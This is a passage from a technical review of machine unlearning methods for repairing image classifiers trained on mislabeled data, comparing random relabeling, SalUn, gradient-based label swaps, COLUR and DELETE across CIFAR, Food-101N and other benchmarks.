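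## What happened when relabeling was tried on mislabeled data

Two studies have tested random relabeling on classifiers trained with wrong labels, and they reached opposite conclusions. In *Learning to Rewind via Iterative Prediction of Past Weights for Practical Unlearning* (2025), Jang, Kim and Youn found that relabeling failed to restore the lost accuracy and added new errors. In August 2026, Santana and Cordeiro found that random relabeling and SalUn, the variant that changes only selected weights, were the most consistent of five methods.

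Both studies used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, and both included a test with 20% of the labels changed at random. The biggest known difference is that Jang and colleagues fine-tuned on the forget set alone, while Santana and Cordeiro mixed in the retain set.

### Relabeling the forget set alone

Jang and colleagues deliberately left out the retain set. They argue that developers who still have all the training data should retrain if the amount is manageable. If there is too much data for retraining, they say, fine-tuning on all of it also takes too much compute, so a practical method should need only the flagged images.

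Researchers gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels, trained a network on the full set, and used the mislabeled images as the forget set. They then compared six unlearning methods. Random relabeling, SalUn and boundary unlearning all assign wrong labels. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the given labels, and the task vector method fine-tunes on the forget set and then moves the weights the opposite way. The sixth method, their own, estimates what the weights were before the network learned the forget set.

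A successful repair would make the model more accurate on new images as it unlearned the wrong labels. Accuracy did not recover with the three relabeling methods, and the models made further mistakes on the flagged images. Gradient ascent and task vectors raised accuracy slightly at first and then lowered it. The new method raised it more and kept most of the gain. The results are shown only as curves, so the exact differences are unknown. Jang and colleagues describe relabeling as "learning to malfunction" because it trains the model to be wrong instead of removing what it learned.

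They repeated the test with larger networks on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, and 20% of the new labels were wrong. Only task vectors and the new method improved test accuracy.

Another of their experiments is closer to the case of cats labeled "dog", because all the wrong labels were the same. They added a hidden mark to 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave every marked image the same label. This is a backdoor attack, which trains a model to give the attacker's chosen label whenever the mark is present. The trained model gave that label for about 93% of the marked images. The relabeling methods again added new errors, while gradient ascent and task vectors led the model to assign many marked images to their true classes. The comparison with cats isn't exact, since a mark is easier to separate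 from the rest of the picture than a long muzzle is.

Relabeling did not always do damage. In a test with a small network and mislabeled data, random relabeling and boundary unlearning kept test accuracy high but failed because they hardly reduced how often the model's predictions matched the wrong labels. Jang and colleagues overtrained a network on only 1% of CIFAR-10 and found that random relabeling and SalUn partly reversed the overfitting. They think the random labels acted as noise that loosened the network's fit to those few images.

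### Relabeling with the retain set mixed in

Santana and Cordeiro ran random relabeling and SalUn for ten passes over the combined forget and retain sets. They had added the label errors to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 themselves, so they knew exactly which images to flag in those datasets. They used the same learning rate for both methods at every noise level rather than tuning it for each test.

They also fine-tuned the model on the retain set alone. This is the most useful comparison because it uses the same correctly labeled images without any replacement labels. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over three runs.

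| Noise | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, random relabeling | CIFAR-10, SalUn | CIFAR-100, fine-tuning | CIFAR-100, random relabeling | CIFAR-100, SalUn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric, 20% | 92.05% | 92.33% | 92.41% | 67.02% | 68.32% | 68.08% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 87.93% | 88.97% | 88.96% | 61.64% | 62.57% | 62.25% |
| Symmetric, 80% | 76.79% | 76.07% | 76.19% | 36.48% | 32.09% | 30.70% |
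| Asymmetric, 40% | 92.79% | 92.39% | 92.58% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Instance-dependent, 20% | 91.84% | 92.28% | 92.44% | 65.46% | 67.55% | 67.79% |
| Instance-dependent, 30% | 91.07% | 91.64% | 91.52% | 61.43% | 65.08% | 64.70% |
| Instance-dependent, 40% | 91.71% | 91.99% | 92.16% | 62.29% | 64.72% | 64.95% |
| Instance-dependent, 50% | 88.11% | 89.28% | 89.26% | 62.62% | 63.92% | 63.37% |

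Random relabeling beat fine-tuning in 12 of the 15 comparisons, usually by about a point or less on CIFAR-10. SalUn's choice of weights made almost no difference. SalUn's results stayed within 0.6 points of random relabeling except on CIFAR-100 with 80% noise, where they were worse.

Relabeling's advantage over fine-tuning was largest on CIFAR-100 with instance-dependent noise, where the wrong label depends on the image. Santana and Cordeiro suggest that the network learns systematic mistakes from such noise, and that relabeling disrupts them better than fine-tuning does. That is plausible because random labels replace a consistent error with scattered ones. But the measurements are noisy, since accuracy varied by up to 3 points between runs and fine-tuning did slightly better with 50% of the labels wrong than with 30%.

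Relabeling was also fast. On CIFAR-100 with 50% instance-dependent noise, it came within about 3 points of the retrained model in 1.15 minutes, while retraining took 15.10 minutes.

Under asymmetric noise, the replacement labels gave no benefit. This test is the closest to the running example, because under the standard asymmetric noise for CIFAR-10, cats and dogs get each other's labels. The original model was 89.36% accurate and the retrained one 93.27%. Fine-tuning on the retain set recovered 88% of that difference and random relabeling 77%, though the two methods differed by only about as much as results varied between runs.

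### Why relabeling lost at 80% noise

On CIFAR-100 with 80% of the labels wrong, fine-tuning beat random relabeling by 4.4 points. A likely reason is that random relabeling doesn't make the training labels much more accurate when the errors were already random.

At this noise level, the forget set has about 40,000 images and the retain set about 10,000. If the replacement labels are drawn at random from 100 classes, only about 400 of the 40,000 images would get their true label, so 79% of the labels in the mixture would still be wrong. Fine-tuning uses only the 10,000 correctly labeled images. In the loss given earlier, $\lambda$ would be 0.25, so the replacement labels would have four times as much weight as the retain set.

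On CIFAR-10, relabeling would give about 4,000 of the flagged images their true label, leaving 72% of the labels wrong. It scored less than a percentage point below the best method, MUNBa, which reached 79.73%. MUNBa searches for weight changes that help with both forgetting and retention.

The same arithmetic makes the success at lower noise levels surprising. With 20% noise on CIFAR-10, relabeling only reduces the share of wrong labels from 20% to 18%, yet the model improved. Ten passes are probably enough to weaken the network's memory of the old wrong labels but too few for it to memorize the new ones. If so, the benefit depends on stopping early.

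### Real labeling errors

Food-101N is a dataset of food photographs with real labeling errors, and it includes information about which labels are wrong. Santana and Cordeiro used this information to choose the forget set.

| Model | Test accuracy | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 71.30% | 703 |
| Gradient ascent | 71.19% | 9 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 72.84% | 36 |
| Random relabeling | 73.10% | 41 |
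| SalUn | 72.86% | 45 |
| MUNBa | 72.75% | 91 |
| Retrained | 74.19% | 422 |

Random relabeling recovered 1.80 of the 2.89 points that retraining gained, in about a tenth of the time. But fine-tuning alone recovered 1.54 points. The 0.26-point difference between the two methods amounts to about 65 of the 25,000 test images, and each method ran only once, so this result doesn't show that the replacement labels helped.

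Developers will rarely find every mislabeled image, so Santana and Cordeiro tested unlearning between 25% and 100% of the mislabeled images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose steadily with the share unlearned, and even partial unlearning gave a substantial gain over the original model. In this test, they used fine-tuning, SalUn and MUNBa, but not random relabeling, and only symmetric noise. They did not test forget sets that included correctly labeled images.

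### When the images belong to no class

Open-set noise reversed the ranking. Santana and Cordeiro replaced some CIFAR-10 training images with CIFAR-100 images and gave those images arbitrary CIFAR-10 labels. In one version, they also mislabeled 30% of the training images.

| Model | 30% foreign images | 60% foreign images | 30% foreign and 30% mislabeled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 95.11% | 95.11% | 89.34% |
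| Retrained | 93.77% | 90.98% | 75.64% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 93.31% | 93.16% | 81.45% |
| Random relabeling | 90.46% | 88.37% | 89.20% |
| SalUn | 91.86% | 90.57% | 89.32% |

With only foreign images, random relabeling did worst, probably because it swaps one meaningless label for another. Gradient ascent did best among the unlearning methods, with 95.03% at the 30% level, but only because it barely changed the model.

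With both kinds of noise, random relabeling was almost 14 points more accurate than retraining but no better than leaving the model unchanged.

Two details make the size of these effects doubtful. First, the original model has exactly the same accuracy with 30% and with 60% foreign images, although the higher share leaves far fewer real CIFAR-10 images to learn from. Second, 60% of the training data was bad in both the middle and the right-hand column, so both retrained models should have learned from about 20,000 correctly labeled images. Yet one is 15 points more accurate than the other, and the paper doesn't explain why. The warning that removing foreign images can hurt may well be right, but the exact figures need replication.

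### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested random errors in 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, so the type of noise cannot explain their disagreement. The stopping point probably can't either, because Jang and colleagues tracked accuracy throughout unlearning and the relabeling methods never restored it.

The retain set is the most likely explanation. The replacement labels were nearly the same in the two studies, and after random relabeling at this noise level, only about a tenth of the labels in the forget set are correct. Jang and colleagues trained on those labels alone. Santana and Cordeiro also trained on a retain set of 40,000 correctly labeled images, which raised the share of correct labels to about 82% and could counteract the errors.

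Several results support this. Under asymmetric noise and on Food-101N, fine-tuning on the retain set achieved most or all of what relabeling did, without any new labels. Gradient ascent, the only method in that study that used no retain set, hardly helped. Under asymmetric noise, it raised accuracy from 89.36% to just 89.53%. (It also had a much lower learning rate, so the missing data may not be the only reason.)

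A separate test by Jang and colleagues shows how much test accuracy a model can lose when it unlearns without the retain set, even if the forgotten data was correctly labeled. They had a model forget half of CIFAR-10 and stopped each method once the model's accuracy on the forget set had fallen to the retrained model's level. The original model's test accuracy was 94.4% and the retrained one's was 91.5%. All six methods ended between 83% and 85%, including the three that assign no labels, so wrong replacement labels can't be the main cause of the drop.

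Fine-tuning on a small amount of clean data can also improve a model on its own. In their tests of SAP, Kodge and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25% symmetric noise, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 images from the retain set. Accuracy rose from 79.5% to 85.2%, compared with 92.5% for retraining. When the errors were confined to two pairs of similar classes, cats with dogs and trucks with automobiles, accuracy rose less, from 86.4% to 88.2%, and retraining reached 93.1%. With only 10% of such noise, fine-tuning didn't help. Fine-tuning on a small clean sample is therefore less effective against mix-ups between similar classes, at least in a network trained from scratch.

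Repair works much better on networks with broader earlier training. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) used fewer than 1,000 correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images, all from the classes that the noise affected, to repair models trained with 40% asymmetric noise. The table compares CLIP, an image model already trained extensively on captioned pictures, with a ResNet-18 that started from random weights.

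| Network | Trained on noisy labels | After fine-tuning on the clean images | Trained without the mislabeled images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 83.1% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| ResNet-18 from random weights | 74.5% | 80.0% | 88.7% |

Fine-tuning closed 87% of the gap for CLIP and 39% for the other network. On Clothing1M, a large collection of clothing photographs with real labeling errors, fine-tuning on 1,000 clean images also raised the accuracy of another pretrained model from 66.4% to 71.6%. Neither Mozafari and colleagues nor Kodge and colleagues tested random relabeling, so their results show the value of clean data but not how it interacts with wrong replacement labels.

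Good pretraining alone does not seem to be enough for relabeling to work. The larger networks that Jang and colleagues tested were pretrained on ImageNet, but relabeling the forget set still didn't improve them.

Tuning may explain part of the disagreement. Jang and colleagues do not report their learning rates for the relabeling methods. They trained the original CIFAR-10 model with the Adam optimizer, whereas Santana and Cordeiro used stochastic gradient descent. Li and Ghosh had found that relabeling with Adam quickly ruined a digit classifier. If Jang and colleagues also used Adam for unlearning, it could have made relabeling look worse.

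SalUn was at a particular disadvantage in the forget-set-only test because Fan and colleagues designed it to train on both the forget and retain sets. Leaving out the retain set removes half of its loss function, so the poor result is weak evidence of how SalUn performs when used as designed.

No published experiment appears to have relabeled the same mislabeled images with and without the retain set while keeping everything else fixed. The evidence for using the retain set therefore comes from comparisons between studies and from tests on correctly labeled images, such as the one in which Cha and colleagues saw a collapse after relabeling 16 images.

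### A third test, with mixed results

In *COLUR*, Sui, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested SalUn on models trained first on a clean part of a dataset and then on the rest, where many labels were wrong. This resembles updating a working system with new, badly labeled data. The forget set contained exactly the mislabeled images. The table gives test accuracy when half the labels in the added data were wrong.

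| Dataset and noise | Before the noisy data | After the noisy data | After gradient ascent | After SalUn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 84.9% | 65.1% | 69.8% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 65.2% | 38.6% | 38.4% | 54.4% |
| Flower-102, symmetric | 90.1% | 66.5% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet, asymmetric | 89.3% | 53.7% | 67.4% | 58.9% |

SalUn recovered most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than half on CIFAR-100, and none on flower images. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, a dataset with 37 classes of cats and dogs, it helped less than gradient ascent. With 75% of the added labels wrong, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 73.3% but lowered accuracy on Oxford-IIIT Pet from 18.9% to 14.4%.

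Dataset size might explain the pattern. The flower and pet datasets have about 6,000 and 3,700 training images, compared with 50,000 in each CIFAR dataset, so they have far fewer correctly labeled examples per class. The flower and pet experiments also used a different network and larger images. The number of classes doesn't explain the pattern, since CIFAR-100 and Flower-102 have almost the same number. The paper doesn't make clear whether SalUn also trained on the correctly labeled images, so this test can't settle the disagreement over the retain set.

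Sui and colleagues conclude that unlearning is not enough by itself, because it weakens the wrong labels without teaching the model anything correct. Their own method follows unlearning with training on labels that two models help to refine. In a test of its parts, the unlearning step alone raised accuracy on flowers only from 66.5% to 67.3%. The two relearning steps without unlearning reached 87.6%, and all three steps together reached 90.5%. (The unlearning step was a form of gradient ascent, not relabeling.)

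*ACD-U* (Fukunaga, Yoshida and Muneyasu, 2026) also combines unlearning with training on noisy labels, but it does the unlearning during the original training run and assigns no replacement labels.

### What the accuracy figures can hide

Santana and Cordeiro report no confusion matrices, so their results cannot rule out a new systematic misclassification. Under asymmetric noise, the randomly relabeled model was 0.88 percentage points less accurate than the retrained one, which is 88 more errors on the 10,000 test images. If all 88 were cats misclassified as trucks, they would make up almost 9% of the cats in the test set. That share could be higher if the relabeled model made fewer errors of other kinds than the retrained one.

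Random labels are unlikely to cause this, because they rarely assign the images to the same wrong class. Boundary unlearning carries a higher risk, but in these studies only Jang and colleagues tested it on mislabeled data. Like the others, they reported accuracy but not which wrong classes the images went to.

Sui and colleagues published confusion matrices for the mislabeled images in CIFAR-10 and Oxford-IIIT Pet. But their CIFAR-10 errors were symmetric, so a mislabeled cat was as likely to start with the label "truck" as "dog". In the pet dataset, every class is a kind of cat or dog, so no image could end up in a class as distant as "truck".

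## Putting the correct label in place of the wrong one

The most direct repair is to relabel the 500 mislabeled cats as "cat" and train the model a little further on them. This works like random relabeling, except that every replacement label is the true one.

Stopping late does less harm than with random labels, because training on the flagged cats now changes the model in the same direction as training on the 4,500 correctly labeled ones. The model's predictions for real dogs that resemble the flagged cats can still shift toward "cat", so the developers need the retain set here too. In Cha and colleagues' ImageNet test, training on even 128 correct labels without a retain set lowered accuracy.

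Santana and Cordeiro added the label errors to CIFAR-10 themselves, so they knew the correct labels, but none of the five methods they compared used those labels. Their results therefore don't show how much more accuracy the correct labels would have recovered.

### Swapping the labels with a formula

Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, derived formulas that swap an old label for a new one by changing the weights directly. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights of the trained model and $L(\theta; D)$ its total loss on the training data $D$. There are $n$ flagged photographs. Photograph number $i$ is $z_i$ with its given label and $\tilde z_i$ with its true label, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The ideal corrected model minimizes the total loss after the old labels' share has been taken out and the new labels' share put in:

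$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_\theta \; L(\theta; D) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\ell(\tilde z_i, \theta) - \ell(z_i, \theta)\big]$$

Finding this minimum exactly would mean training again, so Warnecke and colleagues approximate the change in the weights, $\Delta$. Their first-order update is:

$$\Delta = -\tau\,G, \qquad G = \nabla_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\ell(\tilde z_i, \theta) - \ell(z_i, \theta)\big]$$

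Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights, taken at $\theta^*$, and $\tau$ is a small step size. The first loss in the brackets gives an ordinary training step on the true label. The second has a minus sign, so it reverses a training step on the given label.

With cross-entropy, most of this cancels. For a cat labeled "dog", the difference between the two gradients is the gradient of the dog logit minus the cat logit. The update raises the cat logit relative to the dog logit and does not directly change the truck logit. For the photograph that started at 90% dog and 7% cat, two steps of size 1 directly on the logits bring "cat" to 77%, compared with 61% for ordinary fine-tuning on the label "cat". Fine-tuning is slower because its updates weaken as the model learns the new label. The first-order update does not weaken in this way, so developers have to tune $\tau$ against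 a measure such as accuracy on images with checked labels.

The second-order update replaces $\tau$ with a matrix:

$$\Delta = -H^{-1}\,G$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss at $\theta^*$. If training ended at a minimum, the total gradient there was zero, and swapping the labels leaves a gradient of $G$. Moving the weights by $\Delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\Delta$, so the gradient returns to zero when $H\Delta = -G$. Because $H$ includes the loss on the retain set, the update is small in directions that would quickly raise the loss on other images.

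This argument requires a strictly convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Warnecke and colleagues prove guarantees for models that meet this condition, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Deep networks don't meet it, and the Hessian of a network with 1.8 million weights has more than 3 trillion entries. The researchers therefore estimate $H^{-1}G$ iteratively from samples of the data, without storing the Hessian.

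### How the repair weakened

Warnecke and colleagues tested both updates on CIFAR-10 after swapping labels between pairs of classes, such as cat and truck. Their network reached 87% accuracy with clean labels, and the swapped labels lowered this by about 10% on average. They then supplied the true labels in batches of 512 and updated only the network's last, fully connected layers.

With 2,500 swapped labels, the first-order update, the second-order update and a single pass of fine-tuning on the corrected training data each brought accuracy close to that of the clean model. Accuracy after the repair fell steadily as the number of swapped labels grew, and no method repaired the model sufficiently when 10,000 labels, a fifth of the training set, were swapped. The first-order update and fine-tuning each took about 10 seconds, the second-order update took 20.8 seconds, and retraining took over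 15 minutes.

The decline is partly because both formulas extrapolate from the original weights, and the ideal weights are further away when more labels change. For convex models and changes to features, Warnecke and colleagues proved error bounds that grow in proportion to the number of changed examples for the first-order update, and to the square of that number for the second-order update. Leaving the earlier layers unchanged probably contributed to the decline too.

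On mislabeled images, fine-tuning did about as well as the formulas in about the same time. The formulas did better on a language model that had memorized a telephone number. Both updates removed the number, but an attacker could still have extracted it after one pass of fine-tuning on text with the number replaced.

### Why removal leaves the answer unsettled

A model can still misclassify similar images after the mislabeled ones are completely removed. Yoon, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Unlearning by Model Inversion*, labeled every crossed seven in MNIST (a 7 with a bar through its stem) as "2". They then trained new networks that differed only in what they learned about the crossed sevens.

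| Training on the crossed sevens | Accuracy on new crossed sevens | Accuracy on all other digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeled "2" | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| Left out | 74.5% | 99.5% |
| Outputs of an untrained network as targets | 19.0% | 99.5% |
| Told only "not 2" | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Labeled "7" | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The second row is the retrained model. The percentages fit a test set of 137 crossed sevens, so the retrained model got about 35 of them wrong, while the network with the correct labels got none wrong.

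The retrained model's loss has no term for crossed sevens, so two sets of weights can fit the remaining digits equally well even if one classifies a crossed seven as 7 and the other as 2. Nothing in training favors the first. The prediction then depends on details such as the learning rate and when training stops. Yoon and colleagues found that predictions often switched from one pass to the next during retraining, especially with a high learning rate or a simple network. When they removed all the nines instead, the predictions switched even more, because a 9 resembles both a 4 and a 7.

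The mislabeled cats are a milder case if the retain set has similar cats with the right label. But if most long-muzzled cats were mislabeled, removing them would leave the model with too few examples to classify new ones reliably.

Yoon and colleagues also built a repair method for developers who no longer have the training data. It trains a second network to generate images like the original ones, then fine-tunes the model on them. When the crossed sevens were given correct labels, the repaired model classified 100% of them correctly, even when the developers supplied only 3% of the mislabeled images. Another version trained the model briefly on random labels for the crossed sevens and then on the other generated digits. That model classified only 7% of the crossed sevens correctly, even with every mislabeled image supplied, though some generated digits may have carried the old error.

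### Labels from people

People can supply the true labels, but checking a whole dataset takes too much expert time in fields such as healthcare. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) ranks images for review by how likely the label is to be correct and how hard the image is to label. In realistic conditions, this corrected labels up to four times as effectively as choosing images at random.

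Developers can also plan for corrections before they collect any labels. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) recommends reserving a small part of the annotation budget for relabeling the examples most likely to be wrong. For the same total budget, this matched or beat every alternative tested, including labeling each example three times and taking the majority vote, which covers only a third as many examples.

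The new labels can be wrong too. The majority votes that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 were still wrong 9% of the time. At that rate, 45 of the 500 cat photographs would get another wrong label. The real number could be higher, since someone has already mislabeled these photographs and they may be harder to label than most.

### Labels from the model itself

The easiest way to find a replacement label is to use the model's second choice. If the model gives a flagged photograph 90% for dog and 7% for cat, the developers could take "cat" as the correction. This is reasonable if the model's features still contain some information about the true class, but long training can erase it.

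Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image networks until they had fitted 99–100% of the wrong labels. For each mislabeled image, they then found the nearest class in the network's features, excluding the given label. This was the true class 0% to 8% of the time, less often than the 1-in-9 chance of picking it at random from the nine remaining classes. The result gives less reason to expect boundary unlearning to arrive at the correct label by accident, though Boundary Shrink searches by altering pixels and might do better.

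In *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, Fan and Li (2026) found a likely reason. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise and measured whether each mislabeled image lay closer to the center of its wrong class or its true class. The share of images closer to the wrong class rose from 29% in the first of four blocks of layers to 99.7% in the last.

Li and colleagues recover the true class from gradients instead. For a photograph and a possible label $y$, they compute the gradient $g(y)$ of the loss at selected weights in the last four blocks and keep only its pattern:

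$$q(y) = \frac{|g(y)|}{\|g(y)\|_1}$$

The numerator holds the absolute value of each entry, and the denominator is their sum. Dividing by the sum removes the effect of the gradient's size, which shrinks toward zero as the model memorizes a label. The method averages these patterns for each class and finds the class other than "dog" whose average is most similar to the photograph's pattern. It then recomputes the pattern with that class as the label. If the new label fits its class better than "dog" did, the method flags the photograph and proposes the new label.

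The proposed class was correct for 39% to 93% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset and network, with a median of 73%. At the median rate, 365 of the 500 mislabeled cats would be relabeled "cat" and the other 135 would get a new wrong label. Random relabeling would correct about 56.

Errors between easily confused classes, such as cats labeled "dog", are harder to detect. In a version of CIFAR-100 with human labels, the method flagged 54% of the errors between unrelated classes but only 28% of those between classes in the same broad group.

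### Labels from two models that agree

Sui and colleagues built COLUR to combine unlearning with labels that two models agree on. COLUR starts with a model that was accurate until its developers trained it further on new, badly labeled data. A copy saved before that training serves as the teacher, and the damaged model is the student.

1. Both models classify all the new images.
2. Where they disagree with high confidence, COLUR treats the student's answer as a learned error and unlearns it with gradient ascent.
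3. Where they agree with high confidence, it accepts the shared answer as the label.
4. For the remaining images, it blends the two models' probabilities into a soft label. It then mixes each of these images with a confidently labeled one, pixel by pixel, and trains both models on the mixtures.
5. It trains both models on the confident labels, slightly softened so that the models don't become overconfident, and starts again.

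Sui and colleagues compared COLUR with nine methods for learning from noisy labels. The table gives test accuracy when half the labels in the new data were wrong.

| Dataset and noise | Before the noisy data | Best of the nine other methods | COLUR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 84.9% | 82.1% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 65.2% | 60.2% | 63.9% |
| Flower-102, symmetric | 90.1% | 88.5% | 91.5% |
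| Oxford-IIIT Pet, asymmetric | 89.3% | 89.2% | 91.2% |

A separate test of COLUR's parts gives 90.5% for the flower dataset. On three of the four datasets, the repaired model was better than the model before the noisy data arrived, presumably because it also learned from the new images. When 90% of the new labels were wrong, the damaged model fell to 30.0% on CIFAR-10, and COLUR raised it to 80.3%.

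Most of the gain came from relearning. On the pet dataset, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 69.2% with unlearning alone, to 90.1% with relearning alone, and to 91.2% with both.

COLUR doesn't need a list of the wrong labels, but it needs a teacher that never learned from them. In the running example, the mislabeled cats were in the training data from the start. Any copy saved late in training would probably predict "dog", as the current model does, so COLUR would accept the error as a confident label. A copy from very early in training might work better. Li and colleagues found that after two passes through the data, their models had not yet fitted the wrong labels, and simply comparing predictions with labels gave a good estimate of how many labels were wrong.

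### When the correction is wrong

Two labels from related sources can share an error. Fan and Li examined methods that train on a blend of the given label and a label proposed by the model. They tested this on CIFAR-100 with human labels. The model had learned from those same labels, so on the images whose given labels seemed most trustworthy, its proposal matched the given label 99.7% of the time but was correct only 74.7% of the time.

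Many such methods use one score for both labels. If trust in the given label is 0.1, the proposal automatically gets a weight of 0.9, however doubtful it is. Fan and Li's method, TRACE, scores them separately. With $s_{\text{given}}$ for trust in the given label and $s_{\text{new}}$ for confidence in the proposal, the two weights are:

$$a = s_{\text{given}}, \qquad b = (1 - s_{\text{given}})\,s_{\text{new}}$$

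If trust in "dog" is 0.1 and confidence in the proposed "deer" is 0.4, "deer" gets a weight of 0.36 instead of 0.9. The two weights add up to 0.46 instead of 1, so the photograph counts for less in training.

TRACE improved the proposed labels, but their accuracy still depended heavily on the dataset. Fan and Li measured accuracy on mislabeled images whose given labels had low trust scores. On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, the share of correct proposals rose from 93.8% to 95.8%. On CIFAR-100 with human labels, it rose from 59.7% to 60.4%, so about four in ten corrections would still have added a new error. These models were protected against noise throughout training. A model that has already memorized wrong labels would probably propose worse ones.

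Errors in the test data can also hide the benefit of a correction. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) found that flipping suspected wrong labels barely changed the measured performance of models that predict which apps Google will remove from its store. Fewer than 1% of the apps had their labels flipped. The test labels also came from the same process as the training labels, so a correct prediction could still be marked wrong.

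### The cost of labels and the cost of training

Human labels and computing time can substitute for each other, and which is cheaper depends on the data. In *Minimum Cost Active Labeling*, Qiu, Chintalapudi and Govindan (2020) studied this tradeoff for datasets that had no labels yet. The total cost is the price of the human labels plus the cost of training a classifier to label the remaining images. Their method chose the cheapest split between people and the classifier that kept errors below a set limit. It gave a little over half of CIFAR-10 to the classifier but left CIFAR-100 almost entirely to people, because training a good enough classifier would have cost too much. On some datasets, the method cost a sixth as much as having people label everything.

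Automatic correction can also take a lot of computing. A standard method called confident learning trains several models on different parts of the data and uses each one to check labels it wasn't trained on. Li and colleagues' version took about 23 minutes for four extra models, which together received about three quarters as much training as the original. Developers with enough computing power for that could probably retrain the original model instead. The gradient method took 14 seconds to check 5,000 images using the existing model.

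Whether a repair is worthwhile depends mostly on how many images are flagged. If a person needs five seconds per photograph, relabeling the 500 cats takes about 42 minutes, and fine-tuning then saves the developers a full training run. Food-101N has roughly 62,000 wrong labels, which would take one person 86 hours to correct. Retraining on that dataset took Santana and Cordeiro seven hours on a graphics card, so after relabeling, developers would save little by choosing an approximate repair.

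## Targets that preserve the relations between classes

Developers who can't get correct labels can still avoid teaching the model new errors, such as that a cat is a truck. They can change the target to a set of probabilities that excludes the given label and keeps the model's own ranking of the other classes. They can also change the image so that the new label correctly describes part of it.

### Masking the given label

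DELETE, the method proposed in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, takes its target from a frozen copy of the original model. If the copy gives class $i$ a probability of $q^0_i$, and $u$ is the given label, the target is:

$$p_u = 0, \qquad p_i = \frac{q^0_i}{1 - q^0_u} \;\text{ for } i \neq u$$

The model gives the mislabeled cat probabilities of 0.08 for cat, 0.90 for dog and 0.02 for truck. DELETE sets "dog" to zero and divides the other two by their total, 0.10, which gives 0.80 for cat and 0.20 for truck. It then fine-tunes the model toward these probabilities on the forget set alone, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss.

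The first step, of size 1 on the logits, raises the logit for "cat" by 0.72 and for "truck" by 0.18, and lowers the logit for "dog" by 0.90. After two steps, the probability of "cat" is 56% and that of "dog" is 39%. Two steps toward the plain label "cat" would bring "cat" to 64%, so the softer target is only a little slower.

Unlike a single wrong label, the softer target also gives training a stopping point, because the updates shrink as the model's prediction approaches 80% cat and 20% truck. "Dog" is the only class the model can still over-forget, and that does little harm here.

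DELETE's first step has the same direction as gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the given label. A step of ascent on "dog" would change the three logits by +0.08, −0.10 and +0.02, exactly a ninth of the changes above. In later steps, ascent pushes harder as the probability of "dog" falls, and it never stops. It also raises the leading alternative fastest, which increases that class's lead over the others, whereas DELETE keeps the alternatives near their original proportions.

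### DELETE compared with random relabeling

The main experiments removed whole classes, without using the retain set. The table gives accuracy on new images of the remaining classes.

| Classes removed | Original | Retrained | Random relabeling | DELETE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 95.3% | 95.2% | 82.2% | 95.0% |
| 1 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 77.8% | 77.6% | 67.0% | 76.6% |
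| 20 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 77.7% | 80.4% | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| 1 of 200 (TinyImageNet) | 64.2% | 64.4% | 58.8% | 62.2% |

DELETE stayed within about 2 points of retraining in every row, while random relabeling fell behind by 6 to 21 points. The gap was also large in image segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. The overlap between the predicted and correct regions of the remaining classes was 45% after random relabeling and 69% after DELETE. But in face recognition the two methods were almost equal, at 97.2% and 97.7%.

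Another test supports the idea that preserving the proportions among the other classes helps maintain accuracy on them. The experimenters flattened those proportions by dividing the original logits by a number before computing the target. Dividing by 5 lowered accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-10 classes from 95.0% to 76.9%, and dividing by 15 lowered it to 18.8%. The target still gave the removed class zero probability, so the drop in accuracy came from flattening the proportions.

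Much of DELETE's lead probably depends on leaving out the retain set. In the same paper, SalUn, which uses the same loss as random relabeling, had 70.2% accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-10 classes without the retain set and 93.9% with it, only about a point below DELETE. On CIFAR-100, Bad Teacher with the retain set reached 77.6%, slightly better than DELETE without it. Developers who still have their training data therefore gain less from the masked target than the table suggests.

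The test closest to mislabeled data was a backdoor attack. The experimenters added a small mark to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images a wrong label. The defenders did not know what the mark looked like, so they first estimated it, then used DELETE or gradient ascent to unlearn it. The results below are for a mark of 3 by 3 pixels.

| Defense | Marked images given the attacker's label | Accuracy on clean images |
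| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.8% | 83.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 9.5% | 79.0% |
| Estimated mark, gradient ascent | 8.0% | 79.3% |
| Estimated mark, DELETE | 1.0% | 83.5% |

DELETE removed the attacker's label more completely than gradient ascent and did much less damage to other predictions, as one would expect from a target that training can reach. But the test did not include random relabeling. An attack also counted as defeated whenever the model stopped giving the attacker's label, so the figures don't show how often the model assigned the marked images to their true classes.

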